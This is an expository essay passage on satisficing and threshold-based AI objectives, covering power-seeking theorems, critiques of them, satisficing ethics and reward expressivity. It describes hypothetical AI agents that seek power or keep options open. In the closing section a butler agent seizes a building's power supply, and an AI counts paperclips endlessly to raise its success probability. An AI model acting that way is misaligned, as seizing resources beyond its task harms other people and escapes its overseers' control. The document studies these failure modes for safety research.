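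### Random choice and the number of ways to pass

Choosing at random is not necessarily mild, even though it optimizes nothing. If J is one of the options, the butler trespasses a quarter of the time. If nine neighbors have pressure cookers and the program lists each kitchen as a separate plan, nine of the twelve satisfactory plans involve trespassing, and the probability rises to 75%. Someone could equally well count those nine as one plan, which would bring the probability back to 25%. "Uniformly random" therefore has no definite meaning until someone decides what counts as one option.

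In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a general theorem about this kind of counting. Turner had given the argument for satisficers in a November 2021 forum post. Turner and others had earlier proved that most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open, because doing so leaves more outcomes reachable. The 2022 paper replaces that theorem's assumption that agents are optimal with retargetability, which means, roughly, that changing the agent's goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

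Let θ be the setting that gives the agent its goal, such as a utility function, and let Θ be the set of settings under consideration. For a set of outcomes X, let f(X | θ) be the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in X. Permuting θ means handing the same utilities out to different outcomes, and the orbit of θ contains every version one can get this way. Take two sets of outcomes, K and L. The decision rule f is retargetable from K to L by n permutations if, for each orbit, one can choose n permutations that meet three conditions whenever they are applied to a setting in the orbit that favors K:

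1. each permutation produces a setting under which L is more probable than K;
2. the new setting is still in Θ;
3. different permutations never produce the same setting, even from different starting points.

The theorem is that every orbit then contains at least n times as many settings that favor L as settings that favor K. The proof matches each setting that favors K with n settings that favor L, and no setting that favors L is matched twice.

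Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer picks uniformly at random from the options whose expected utility is at least t. If the utility is the indicator I, its expected value is the joint success probability, so a butler with several thresholds and a random tie-breaking rule fits this definition. Turner and Tadepalli show that the tendency toward L holds for such an agent if the number of options is finite and L contains n copies of K. This means that there are n ways of swapping outcomes, and each turns K into part of L but leaves the other copies and the whole menu unchanged.

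Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Pac-Man as an example. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost eats him. If he goes right, he can get a cherry or an apple. Let K contain only the ghost, and let L contain the two fruits. Swapping the ghost with the cherry gives one copy of K inside L, and swapping it with the apple gives another, so n = 2. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli work out the satisficer's choices for a threshold of 3, and the other two rows follow in the same way.

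| Threshold | Outcomes that pass | Fruit more probable | Equally probable | Ghost more probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 0 | 3 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

With a threshold of 7 only the best outcome passes, so the satisficer behaves like a maximizer. With a threshold of 3, two outcomes pass. If they are the two fruits, Pac-Man certainly survives, and otherwise he has an even chance. (The paper's caption gives two-thirds as the share of assignments that strictly favor the fruit, but its own entries for the satisficer show one-third and a tie in the rest. The theorem only needs the first count to be at least twice the last, and 2 is at least twice 0.)

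Averaged over the six assignments, the probability of going for the fruit is 2/3 in every row, so an easily satisfied agent is as likely to choose the larger set as a demanding one. With a threshold of 0, the agent favors the fruit under all six assignments because two of the three outcomes are fruit.

This satisficer chooses at random where to end up and then competently goes there, which is why its random choice keeps Pac-Man alive, while a player who presses buttons at random soon gets eaten. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, far more of the possible final screens lie outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that picks one at random will probably leave the room if it can. They note that DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, isn't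 good enough at exploring to find the way out. No reward function can redirect it to another room, so their theorem doesn't apply to it.

### When the conditions fail

The requirement about copies is stricter than "L has more members". Suppose K contains one certain outcome and L contains two gambles between a second and a third outcome, at odds of 30:70 and 70:30. L has twice as many options, but no relabeling of outcomes turns a certainty into a gamble, so L contains no copy of K. Now suppose the three outcomes have utilities 10, 9 and 0 in some order, and the threshold is 8. In four of the six possible assignments, the certain outcome is worth 10 or 9 and neither gamble reaches 8, so the agent takes the certain outcome. The agent takes a gamble only in the other two, where the certain outcome is worth 0.

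The tendency can also disappear if the agent doesn't break ties at random. Suppose Pac-Man has a threshold of 3 and chooses the ghost whenever it meets that threshold. The ghost is worth 10 or 5 under four of the six assignments, so he dies in those four and survives in the other two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the paper's most general result about utilities covers decision rules that depend only on the options' expected utilities, and this rule also depends on which outcome is the ghost.

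When several options meet all the thresholds, a satisficer can use a further rule to choose among them. For a machine, "shut down whenever shutting down is satisfactory" may be quite a sensible rule. A maximizer that gives its options utilities of 10, 5 and 0 couldn't use this rule, because it never has a tie to break. Thresholds don't make a satisficer cautious by themselves, but they leave room for a cautious rule that a finely graded utility doesn't.

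### One fixed set of thresholds

The theorem compares a goal with its permuted versions, but the butler has only one goal. The function I marks three of the original five plans as satisfactory, and permuting it produces ten functions, one for each possible trio. Only three of these are goals that anyone could give the butler by setting a minimum temperature, a maximum time and a maximum cost. Six of the trios include E, the worst plan on every criterion, so any limits that admit E admit all five plans. Another trio is B, C and D, but any limits that admit those three also admit A.

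If Θ contains only these three, the counting argument can fail. A random satisficer with the goal {A, C, D} favors A over B. Swapping A and B would give {B, C, D}, which no set of limits produces, so the second condition of retargetability fails. The satisficer favors A over B under one of the three goals and treats them equally under the other two, so it never favors B.

The outcome of a random choice under a particular set of thresholds depends on which plans meet them. The butler choosing at random among plans A, B, C and J trespasses with probability 1/4, whatever it would have done with permuted goals. If no satisfactory plan involves trespassing, the probability is zero.

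Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a broader version of this point, mainly about the earlier theorem on optimal agents. Thorstad objects to "designer neutrality" because we want to know what will happen given the choices human designers will actually make, not what would happen if they applied no judgment. The theorem doesn't show that the right goal is hard to choose, so a reply on those grounds needs a separate argument. Thorstad also points out that avoiding shutdown and keeping options open are much weaker than disempowering humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, again concludes that the leading defenses, theorems included, fail to establish a claim strong enough to imply such disempowerment. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic and finds an important kernel of truth in the idea,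 but argues that it should predict behavior better where agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

Turner and Tadepalli write that their results don't prove that people will build unaligned agents that seek power over the world. They list cases where the results are not concerning or do not apply, including an AI that is aligned with human interests and one whose decisions aren't retargetable. The theorem does undermine the hope that an agent is safe merely because it chooses at random among "good enough" options. How much this matters in practice depends largely on whether the designer's mistakes look like random relabelings. Forgetting to mention the neighbors is not a relabeling, as swapping the utilities of hot and cold tea would be. But the omission adds satisfactory plans, and if most of those involve the neighbors, a random choice will usually pick one that does.

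### Taking a worse option for no reason

Moral philosophers have a different complaint about ties. Satisficing consequentialism is the view that an act is permissible if its consequences are good enough, even if another act would have better ones. It is attractive because it seems to demand less of people than a duty always to do the best. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, formulates several versions of the view and argues that each permits an agent to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one.

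Suppose fifteen people are drowning, saving five is good enough, and an automatic raft is about to save ten. You push the raft off course, and it saves only five. The simplest version of the view permits this because your act meets the threshold, even though it took more effort than doing nothing and caused five more people to drown. Requiring the satisfactory act with the best consequences would rule this out, but it would also make the threshold redundant. The best act overall is satisfactory whenever any act is, so the threshold would not affect the choice, just as the 70°C threshold does not affect what the hottest-first butler chooses.

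Chappell (2019), in *Willpower Satisficing*, accepts Bradley's objection to a baseline of good consequences and sets a limit on effort instead. *Satisficing by Effort* (2011), a blog post, had already given the idea in a paragraph. On this view, there is a ceiling on how much willpower morality can require, and people must do as much good as they can within it. An act is permissible if and only if every alternative that would do more good requires more willpower than both the ceiling and the act itself.

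Suppose the ceiling is 4 units of willpower. Leaving the raft alone saves ten people and takes no willpower. Also throwing a rope saves twelve and takes 3 units. Swimming out saves fifteen and takes 9. Deflecting the raft is now impermissible, and so is merely leaving it alone, because throwing the rope does more good within the ceiling. Throwing the rope and swimming out are both permissible. An act that takes 8 units and saves only eleven is impermissible, because someone willing to use that much willpower could have thrown the rope.

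Bradley had already considered versions that refer to personal sacrifice, and argued that they fail. Chappell measures willpower rather than loss of welfare, partly because exercise can be good for a lazy person and still hard to do. Slater, in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, finds effort-based versions too permissive. A fixed ceiling might cause trouble because, if holding back from a killing took someone more willpower than the ceiling, the rule would not count holding back among the alternatives. Chappell wants the ceiling to depend on the situation, and to be higher for vicious people, so that they cannot use their difficulty in caring about others as an excuse.

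Chappell calls the general structure "constrained maximizing", in which the thresholds restrict the burden and the agent maximizes the good within them. This suits moral theory, where "utility" stands for the actual goodness of the outcome, and more goodness is better by definition. But the same structure turned the butler into a maximizer of temperature. A designer who has only an imperfect measure of the good can't use Chappell's reply to justify increasing that measure as far as time and money allow.

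Bradley's argument therefore applies to some criteria and not to others. It applies fairly clearly to money. If two plans are identical except that one costs 30 cents less, the owner should prefer the cheaper one, and a butler that chooses by tossing a coin wastes money. The argument doesn't apply to the temperature of tea. Tea at 90°C isn't better than tea at 75°C, and may well be worse, so the owner loses nothing if the butler serves the cooler cup. The 70°C threshold in the simpler task was a convenient way to write "hot enough" and didn't imply that hotter is always better.

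One might try to satisfy Bradley without favoring any criterion by discarding each plan that another satisfactory plan beats on at least one criterion and matches or beats on the rest. This filter removes none of A, B and C, since each has an advantage over the others. But J is hotter, faster and cheaper than A. If the butler assumes that more is better on every criterion, it must reject A, an ordinary cup of tea at 75°C, because of J, a cup at 120°C from a stolen pressure cooker. The filter also never removes a plan that beats all others on some criterion, however extreme that plan is.

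Tucker (2017) distinguishes satisficing from motivated submaximization, in which a person takes less than the best because the better option would require sacrificing something else they care about. The better option might violate someone's rights, for example. A butler that passes over J because the pressure cooker belongs to someone else is submaximizing in this sense, for a reason that the three thresholds don't include. Bradley's objection is most convincing when the better option requires no such sacrifice, but a designer who has measured only temperature, time and money can rarely know whether it does.

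## Why thresholds on expected values do not merge into one expected utility

When the butler knows exactly what each plan will produce, a threshold can only apply to that result. When results are uncertain, a threshold can apply to each possible outcome before averaging, or to the average itself. Thresholds on outcomes still combine into a single indicator utility, but thresholds on averages usually don't combine into any single expected utility.

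### Capping before or after averaging

The satisficer in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* has a target of 9 expected paperclips. A commenter on the post pointed out that this agent in effect has the utility min(E[U], 9), where U is the number of paperclips and E is the expected value. It would be content with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. The commenter found it more intuitive for a satisficer to maximize E[min(U, 9)], which caps each outcome at 9 before averaging. That gamble is then worth almost nothing, and the agent makes nine paperclips instead.

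In the table, the agent gets no paperclips if a gamble fails.

| Lottery | E[U] | min(E[U], 9) | E[min(U, 9)] | Probability of at least 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine for certain | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 90% chance of ten | 9 | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ | 10 | 9 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

All three lotteries tie when the cap applies to the average, but only the first gets the full 9 when it applies to each outcome before averaging. In that case, any chance of falling short lowers the average, and no surplus can make up for it.

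The function min(U, 9) assigns a number to each outcome, so an agent that maximizes its expected value is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. But min(E[U], 9) assigns a number to each lottery, and one can't compute it by averaging over outcomes. The two are easy to confuse. One of another commenter's proposals was a utility equal to the expected number of paperclips, capped at 9. Armstrong replied that this was just a maximizer with a bounded utility function. That is true of E[min(U, 9)], but the commenter's formula caps the expected value itself.

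A third commenter claimed that the satisficer is "exactly equivalent" to a maximizer of V, which is 1 if U is above the required level and 0 otherwise. This is the indicator argument for a single criterion, and it also applies the threshold to each outcome before averaging. Another commenter suggested a choice between a certain 20 paperclips and a 90% chance of an astronomical number. If the required level is 9, a maximizer of V takes the 20, since the gamble fails one time in ten. An agent that only needs the expected number of paperclips to reach 9 has no reason to prefer either, since both options meet that requirement.

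### One afternoon or many

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Its return is the total reward it collects, usually with later rewards discounted. With several objectives, the return is a vector, and a utility function u turns it into one number. Researchers have names for the two orders of averaging and applying u. The scalarized expected return (SER), u(E[return]), averages the returns and then applies u. The expected scalarized return (ESR), E[u(return)], applies u to each return and then averages the results.

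*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return* (Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé) explains when SER and ESR are appropriate. A mining company that supplies several resources cares about the average amounts it produces, so SER suits it. A patient goes through a treatment once and doesn't benefit from a good average over other patients, so ESR is the right criterion. Repetition alone doesn't make SER appropriate, because a commuter whose journey is quick on some days and miserable on others may be worse off than if every journey were average.

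In their example, a cook must catch fish at a river and then gather wood to grill them. Each attempt to catch a fish succeeds with probability 0.1, each attempt to find a piece of wood with probability 0.9, and walking to the woods takes one step. Grilling a fish takes two pieces of wood, so the utility is the smaller of the number of fish and half the number of pieces of wood, rounded down.

Suppose the cook has 20 steps and tosses a coin to decide whether to spend all of them on fish or all of them on wood. Fishing brings in 2 fish on average, and going for wood brings in 19 × 0.9 = 17.1 pieces. The coin toss yields an average of 1 fish and 8.55 pieces of wood, which is worth one grilled fish under SER. But the cook never has both fish and wood, so the ESR is 0. Requiring an expected value of at least one fish and two pieces of wood wouldn't rule out this policy, since its averages meet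 both thresholds.

The mining company's case resembles the patient's if we count the whole year as one outcome. Over many independent shipments, the average is very likely to be close to the expected value. So unless the expected value is right at the threshold, a threshold on it has nearly the same effect as a threshold on the average the company achieves over the year. A utility that is 1 for years whose average meets the threshold and 0 for other years can represent that second threshold. This argument doesn't apply to agents that put a threshold on the expected value of something that happens only once.

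SER and ESR agree if u is a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal-form games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) proves this for games. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone, and every finite game with ordinary payoffs has at least one if players may randomize. This guarantee still holds under ESR, because applying each player's utility to the payoffs produces an ordinary game. Under SER with nonlinear utilities, Rădulescu and colleagues found games with no Nash equilibrium.

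### Armstrong's reduction of two thresholds to one

One reader of the 2011 post objected that an agent might want enough of several things, in which case maximizing one could ruin its chances of getting enough of another. Armstrong answered that this "reduces to the single case". To require E(U₁) > N₁ and E(U₂) > N₂, one can define

U₃ = min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂)

and require E(U₃) > 0. In each outcome, U₃ is the smaller of the two margins. The reader replied that this brings in many more constraints, and that an agent that cares about hundreds of things would find it hard to neglect the remaining ones completely. Armstrong's response was that combining the utilities was sensible, but that an agent with several thresholds was still the same as an agent with one.

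The new requirement is sufficient. U₃ is never larger than either margin, so its expected value can't be larger than either expected margin. If E(U₃) is positive, both expected margins are positive too.

It isn't necessary, though. Suppose a workshop needs more than 5 paperclips and more than 5 staples, and its manager tosses a fair coin. Heads produces 8 paperclips and 4 staples, and tails produces 4 paperclips and 8 staples.

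| Result | Paperclip margin | Staple margin | U₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| Tails | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| Expected value | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The coin toss meets both of the original requirements but fails Armstrong's. The original pair is equivalent to min(E(U₁) − N₁, E(U₂) − N₂) > 0, which takes the minimum after averaging, while Armstrong's version takes it before. The two versions give the same number only if the same criterion has the smaller margin, or ties for it, in every outcome that can occur. In the workshop, the coin determines which criterion falls short, so the two numbers differ.

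The coin toss always leaves the workshop short of something, which is a reason to reject it, as U₃ does. But U₃ doesn't reliably reject lotteries that are likely to cause a shortfall. A lottery with a 10% chance of margins (+100, +100) and a 90% chance of (−1, −1) has E(U₃) = 10 − 0.9 = 9.1, so it passes easily while missing both thresholds nine times in ten.

Adding the margins instead of taking the smaller one makes the test accept some lotteries that it should reject, for the same reason that the weighted score for the tea was too lenient. The minimum, though, rejects some lotteries that it should accept, so it's natural to look for a function in between that classifies every lottery correctly.

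### Why no other function works

No function v and number c satisfy E(v) > c for exactly the lotteries that meet both of the workshop's requirements. Suppose some did. Producing the heads result for certain misses the staple threshold, and producing the tails result for certain misses the paperclip threshold, so v(heads) and v(tails) are both at most c. The expected value of v for the coin toss is halfway between them, so it is also at most c. The coin toss therefore fails the test E(v) > c, although it meets both requirements.

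The general argument is geometric. A lottery over m outcomes is a list of m probabilities p₁, …, pₘ, and the expected value of u is p₁u₁ + … + pₘuₘ. The lotteries whose expected value equals a given threshold lie on a flat boundary, and those that meet the threshold lie on the boundary or on one side of it, in a region called a half-space. With three outcomes, the possible lotteries fill a triangle, and each threshold cuts it along a straight line. If two of these lines cross inside the triangle, the lotteries that meet both thresholds form a wedge, which no single straight cut can produce.

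The proof needs two assumptions:

1. Some lottery r meets both thresholds with room to spare.
2. Neither threshold is redundant, so some lottery p meets the first but misses the second, and some lottery q meets the second but misses the first.

If we gradually mix r into p, the expected margin on the second criterion rises steadily from negative to positive. Stopping just before it reaches zero gives a mixture, p′, that misses the second threshold by as little as we like. However small that miss is, p′ clears the first threshold by at least some fixed positive amount, because it contains a substantial share of r. Mixing r into q in the same way gives q′, which just misses the first threshold and clears the second by at least a fixed positive amount.

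A fair coin toss between p′ and q′ meets both thresholds, because on each criterion one lottery's comfortable surplus outweighs the other's tiny shortfall. But any expected-utility threshold that rejects both p′ and q′ also rejects every mixture of them, so no single utility function and cutoff can match the two thresholds. The same proof works for a longer list of thresholds if some lottery meets them all with room to spare and at least two of the thresholds each exclude a lottery that meets all the others.

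Both assumptions matter. If the expected temperature must be at least 70°C and also at least 60°C, the 60°C threshold is redundant, so one threshold is enough. The first assumption fails when thresholds require certainty. Suppose there must be no chance that the tea is cold and no chance that it is late. Each threshold requires a probability of 1, which no lottery can exceed, so none can meet the threshold with room to spare. These two thresholds merge into one, which requires the tea to be both hot and on time with probability 1.

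### The independence axiom

An agent that accepts exactly the lotteries with E[U] ≥ 5 isn't maximizing any expected utility, even though one expected utility with a cutoff describes what it accepts. The accepted lotteries form a single half-space, which includes an even chance of U = 10 or U = 0. If that gamble had the highest possible expected utility under some utility function, both of its outcomes would have to be best under that function, so the agent would also accept a certain U = 0, which it rejects because 0 is below 5.

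The standard test for expected utility is a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state for preferences between lotteries. A utility function on outcomes whose expected value ranks all the lotteries correctly exists if and only if the preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
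- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, doesn't change how they compare.
- Continuity: if q ranks between p and r, the agent is indifferent between q and some mixture of p and r.

Suppose an agent ranks lotteries by W, which is 1 if E[U] ≥ 5 and 0 otherwise. A guaranteed utility of 10 has an expected value of 10, and an even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected value of 5, so W is 1 for both and the agent is indifferent between them. Mixing each lottery 50-50 with a guaranteed 0 lowers the expected values to 5 and 2.5, so only the first mixture meets the threshold. The agent therefore strictly prefers the first mixture, which violates the independence axiom of expected utility.

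W satisfies the other three axioms. It gives every lottery a number, so the comparisons are complete and transitive. It satisfies continuity because it has only two levels, so a lottery ranked between two others must tie with at least one of them.

The violation can affect behavior when an agent makes choices in sequence. Suppose a coin is tossed first, and the agent gets 0 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the agent chooses between a certain 10 and an even chance of 10 or 0. Before the toss, only a plan to take the certain 10 meets the threshold. After heads, both options meet it, and a tie-breaking rule might pick the gamble. An agent that chooses a whole policy in advance and sticks to it avoids the problem, but one that reapplies the threshold at each step may abandon the only plan it found acceptable.

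Replacing the single number with a vector doesn't restore an expected-utility description. Shakerinava and colleagues also cite a theorem by Hausner (1954) that drops continuity but keeps the other three axioms. The agent's preferences then correspond to several expected utilities in lexicographic order, as when the hottest-first butler puts the thresholds before heat. They apply the theorem to an outcome so unsafe that any chance of it outweighs everything else. But the theorem still requires independence, the axiom that the threshold on an average breaks.

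A function on lotteries or policies can still record which ones meet the expectation thresholds, as it can for any set of them. W does this for one threshold, and the smallest expected margin does it for several. But we can't generally find a utility function on outcomes whose average picks out the same ones. This may count against the thresholds or against the axioms. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) ask of their own examples whether some reasonable objectives violate the axioms or whether the objectives are unreasonable.

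### Averages and probabilities over long runs

Most work on agents that make many decisions in a row uses Markov decision processes, which have a set of states and a set of actions, and in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Komárková and Křetínský, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of requirement on the long-run average reward. Under expectation semantics, the expected value of this average must reach a given level. Under satisfaction semantics, a run's average must reach a given level with at least a given probability.

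One of their examples sets a threshold on an expected value and another on a probability. A company promises premium customers an expected download speed of 10 megabits per second, and that 95% of connections will run at 5 or more. Neither promise implies the other. If half the connections run at 20 and the rest don't work, the company keeps the first promise but breaks the second. If all of them run at 5, it keeps the second but breaks the first.

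With several criteria, satisfaction semantics splits further into two versions. The conjunctive version sets a minimum probability for meeting each criterion, and the joint version sets a minimum probability for meeting all of them at once. If the butler's tea is cold 5% of the time and late 5% of the time, it meets two separate requirements of 95%. But if it is never both cold and late, only 90% of the cups are both hot and on time.

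The half-space argument also applies to probabilities, because a probability is the expected value of an indicator. The joint version sets one expectation threshold, on the indicator utility I, while the conjunctive version sets a separate one on each criterion's indicator, and these separate thresholds generally don't merge. Chatterjee and colleagues note that the two versions coincide when the required probabilities are all 1, the case the proof had to exclude.

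Agents with such requirements may also need to randomize. Suppose a courier can take a toll road, which earns $10 and costs $2 in tolls, or a free road, which earns nothing. If expected tolls may not exceed $1, the best policy is to take the toll road half the time, for average earnings of $5. A maximizer of a fixed expected utility never needs to randomize, because a mixture is worth the average of its parts and can't beat the better one. If we score the courier by earnings minus five times the tolls, both roads and every mixture of them score 0. Maximizing that score allows the best policy, but it equally allows taking the toll road every day.

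This example is a small constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent maximizes one expected return while keeping other expected costs within limits. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same framework and notes that the best policy may have to be random. Chatterjee and colleagues find that an agent with a single reward may need both memory and randomness to meet an expectation requirement and a probability requirement below 1 at the same time, but needs neither if it has only one of these requirements. Shakerinava and colleagues report that the best policies under a strict order of priorities keep many convenient properties of ordinary reward maximization, while those under expected-cost constraints do not.

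### Which sets of policies a reward can pick out

In reinforcement learning, designers usually specify a task with a Markov reward, a number that depends only on the current step, such as the present state and action. The reward hypothesis is the claim that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of some such reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim on several kinds of task, including a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the set if all the acceptable policies are optimal from the starting state and all the others are worse. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

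Some environments have sets of policies that no Markov reward can express. This theorem concerns environments with finitely many states and actions, a given discount factor, policies that don't randomize, and rewards that are neither random nor dependent on history.

Their main example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that use a different action in each state. Suppose the agent alternates between the states whichever action it takes. Together, the two acceptable policies use each action once in each state, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The two pairs therefore have the same total value under any Markov reward, so if both acceptable policies are optimal, both unacceptable ones are too.

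How common such cases are depends on the environment and the task. Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of policies at a time in small environments, and in nearly every setting no reward could express some of the sets. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists.

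Some of the failures are less worrying. In another example from their paper, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, and the task accepts one but not the other. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that these policies lead to the same distribution of outcomes, so an agent whose preferences concern outcomes has no reason to distinguish them.

Two thresholds on expected values can separate the acceptable policies from the others in the alternating example. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives the agent one point each time it uses the second action and requires the expected total, with a discount factor of 0.9, to be between 2 and 8. If the agent alternates between the states, always using the second action scores 10, never using it scores 0, and the two acceptable policies score about 4.7 and 5.3, so only the acceptable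 policies meet both thresholds.

Miura then works out exactly when one threshold is enough and when several are. Represent each policy by the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Its expected return is a weighted sum of these numbers, just as expected utility is a weighted sum of probabilities. The convex hull of a group of policies is the set of all weighted averages of their points. For finite sets of acceptable and unacceptable policies that do not change over time, in a finite environment:

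- one expectation threshold can separate them if and only if the two convex hulls don't overlap;
- some number of expectation thresholds, all of which a policy must meet, can separate them if and only if no unacceptable policy lies in the convex hull of the acceptable ones.

The workshop shows how the two conditions differ. The coin toss lies halfway between heads and tails, so it is in the convex hull of the unacceptable options, and one threshold can't separate it from them. Two thresholds can, because neither heads nor tails lies in the convex hull of the acceptable options, which here contains only the coin toss. If no policy randomizes, and no acceptable policy has the same expected counts as an unacceptable one, some set of thresholds always separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones. Miura observes that sets of acceptable policies like these can violate the independence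 axiom.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require more of a reward, namely that it rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. They argue that a learning agent in a complex environment will rarely find an optimal policy, so the reward also has to be right about the policies it does find. (If the reward only had to make one chosen policy optimal, they note, some Markov reward could do it for any policy that is deterministic and doesn't change over time.)

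Their first theorem concerns rankings that depend only on the expected returns of several rewards. A single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking, in the same environment and with the same discount factor, only if a weighted sum of the original rewards does. This has consequences for three ways of using thresholds:

- Ranking policies by how many expected returns reach their thresholds is impossible with one reward if at least one threshold separates some policies from others.
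- Ranking policies by their lowest expected return is impossible unless the same reward is always the lowest.
- Maximizing one expected return once another reaches its threshold is impossible unless the two rewards are equivalent or the threshold makes no real difference.

The first result holds because expected return changes continuously as an agent gradually shifts from one policy to another. It takes every value between those of the two policies, so it can't match a ranking that counts thresholds and has only a few levels. For the same reason, it can't reproduce a two-level ranking that separates policies that meet all the expectation thresholds from those that don't. The second result covers the corrected version of Armstrong's function, because subtracting a suitable constant from each reward turns expected returns into expected margins.

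These results are somewhat less of a problem for a satisficer than for a maximizer. A satisficer doesn't need to rank the policies it rejects, so Miura's conditions are closer to what it requires. But a designer who trains the satisficer by rewarding gradual improvement does need to rank those policies.

Skalse and Abate also show that Markov rewards can't capture many attitudes to risk, even when u is inside the average. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories the same way and the discount factor is at least 0.5, the return from one must be a constant plus a positive multiple of the return from the other. No Markov reward can therefore make an agent value the logarithm of another reward's return, for example. The theorem doesn't directly cover the paperclip function min(U, 9), because the cap creates ties between histories that U ranks differently. The theorem's conclusion can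 fail if only some histories are possible, as in a tree-shaped environment that never returns to an earlier state.

Letting rewards depend on the agent's whole history helps with the alternating task, since one could reward the agent for any history in which it uses a different action in each state, but it doesn't help with thresholds on expected values. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives, in environments with finitely many states and actions, for agents whose policies may be random but don't change over time. They judged each by the rankings of policies it can express.

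They found that if the expectation can contain arbitrary functions of the return, several rewards can express no more than one can. Either can express any assignment of numbers to complete histories. So for thresholds on outcomes, Armstrong was right that several reduce to one. The proof encodes a whole history in a single number, so the function of the return it needs may be very irregular and hard to optimize.

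A threshold on an expected value can't generally be rewritten as a single expected utility, even when there is only one reward. Subramani and colleagues consider an agent that wants a particular history to occur with a probability of at least 0.5 and doesn't care how far the probability exceeds that. No utility function on histories can express this ranking. A function that encourages the history must give it a higher value than the others, so the agent always gains by making it more probable, even beyond 0.5.

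## Maximizing the probability of meeting every threshold

For thresholds on outcomes, the expected value of the indicator utility I has a simple meaning:

E[I] = 1 × P(all thresholds met) + 0 × P(at least one missed) = P(all thresholds met).

An agent that maximizes the expected value of I therefore maximizes the joint success probability.

Uncertainty usually breaks the ties between satisfactory plans. If A works 97% of the time and C works 98% of the time, the butler strictly prefers C. Although the utility function I has only two levels for outcomes, it can rank uncertain plans as finely as any other utility, because exact ties between probabilities are rare. A cautious tie-breaking rule would therefore rarely apply.

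### Doubt that never quite vanishes

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers a programmer who tries to make a paperclip-producing AI safe by telling it to make a million paperclips and then stop. Bostrom objects that a reasonable AI never assigns a probability of exactly zero to having failed. Counting the paperclips again therefore has a higher expected utility than halting, and the AI may turn more and more of its surroundings into equipment for counting. He makes an exception for an AI with a special kind of motivation system or a goal that penalizes wide-ranging effects on the world.

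This problem arises whatever the size of the target. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, gives the example of an agent that wants only ten paperclips but can always gain by becoming more certain that there are ten. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes an agent with the same problem, which keeps recounting its paperclips.

The cap on utility does not stop an agent that maximizes E[I] from making further effort. An agent that is already 99.99% sure of success can gain at most 0.0001, but it values nothing else that would make this gain small by comparison. Multiplying or dividing I by a million would leave all its choices the same.

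Counting paperclips doesn't make any, but it can raise the probability of success if the agent can act on the result. Suppose the butler is 99% sure that the tea is hot, and it has a perfect thermometer. With probability 0.99 the reading raises its confidence to 1, and with probability 0.01 it lowers it to 0. Its average confidence stays at 0.99, so the measurement has no value if it can't lead to any action. If a bad reading leaves time for a second attempt that works nine times in ten, the probability of success rises to 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999.

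A deadline can therefore end the checking. If the tea has to be ready within ten minutes, nothing the butler does after that can change whether it was. An order for a million paperclips by midnight is likewise settled at midnight, but without a date the agent could go on correcting a miscount forever. Before the deadline, though, the agent has as much reason as ever to improve its chances, so a butler that expects to make tea at four o'clock can spend all morning securing the kettle.

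Suppose the butler has four plans for the tea.

| Plan | What the butler does | Joint success probability | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | boils the kettle once | 0.95 | 1 in 20 |
| Thermometer | also checks the tea and reheats it if necessary | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Spare kettle | also keeps a second kettle ready | 0.995 | 1 in 200 |
| Power supply | also seizes the building's power supply, so that nobody else can overload it | 0.9999 | 1 in 10,000 |

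All four options meet the 95% requirement in Heitzig's original example, but a maximizer of E[I] takes the last one and seizes the power supply. This saves 49 more cups in every 10,000 than the spare kettle does, but the other tenants lose their electricity. One would hope for the thermometer and the spare kettle from a conscientious butler. But the butler seizes the power supply for the same reason that it checks the tea, which is to increase E[I], and I does not distinguish between the two actions.

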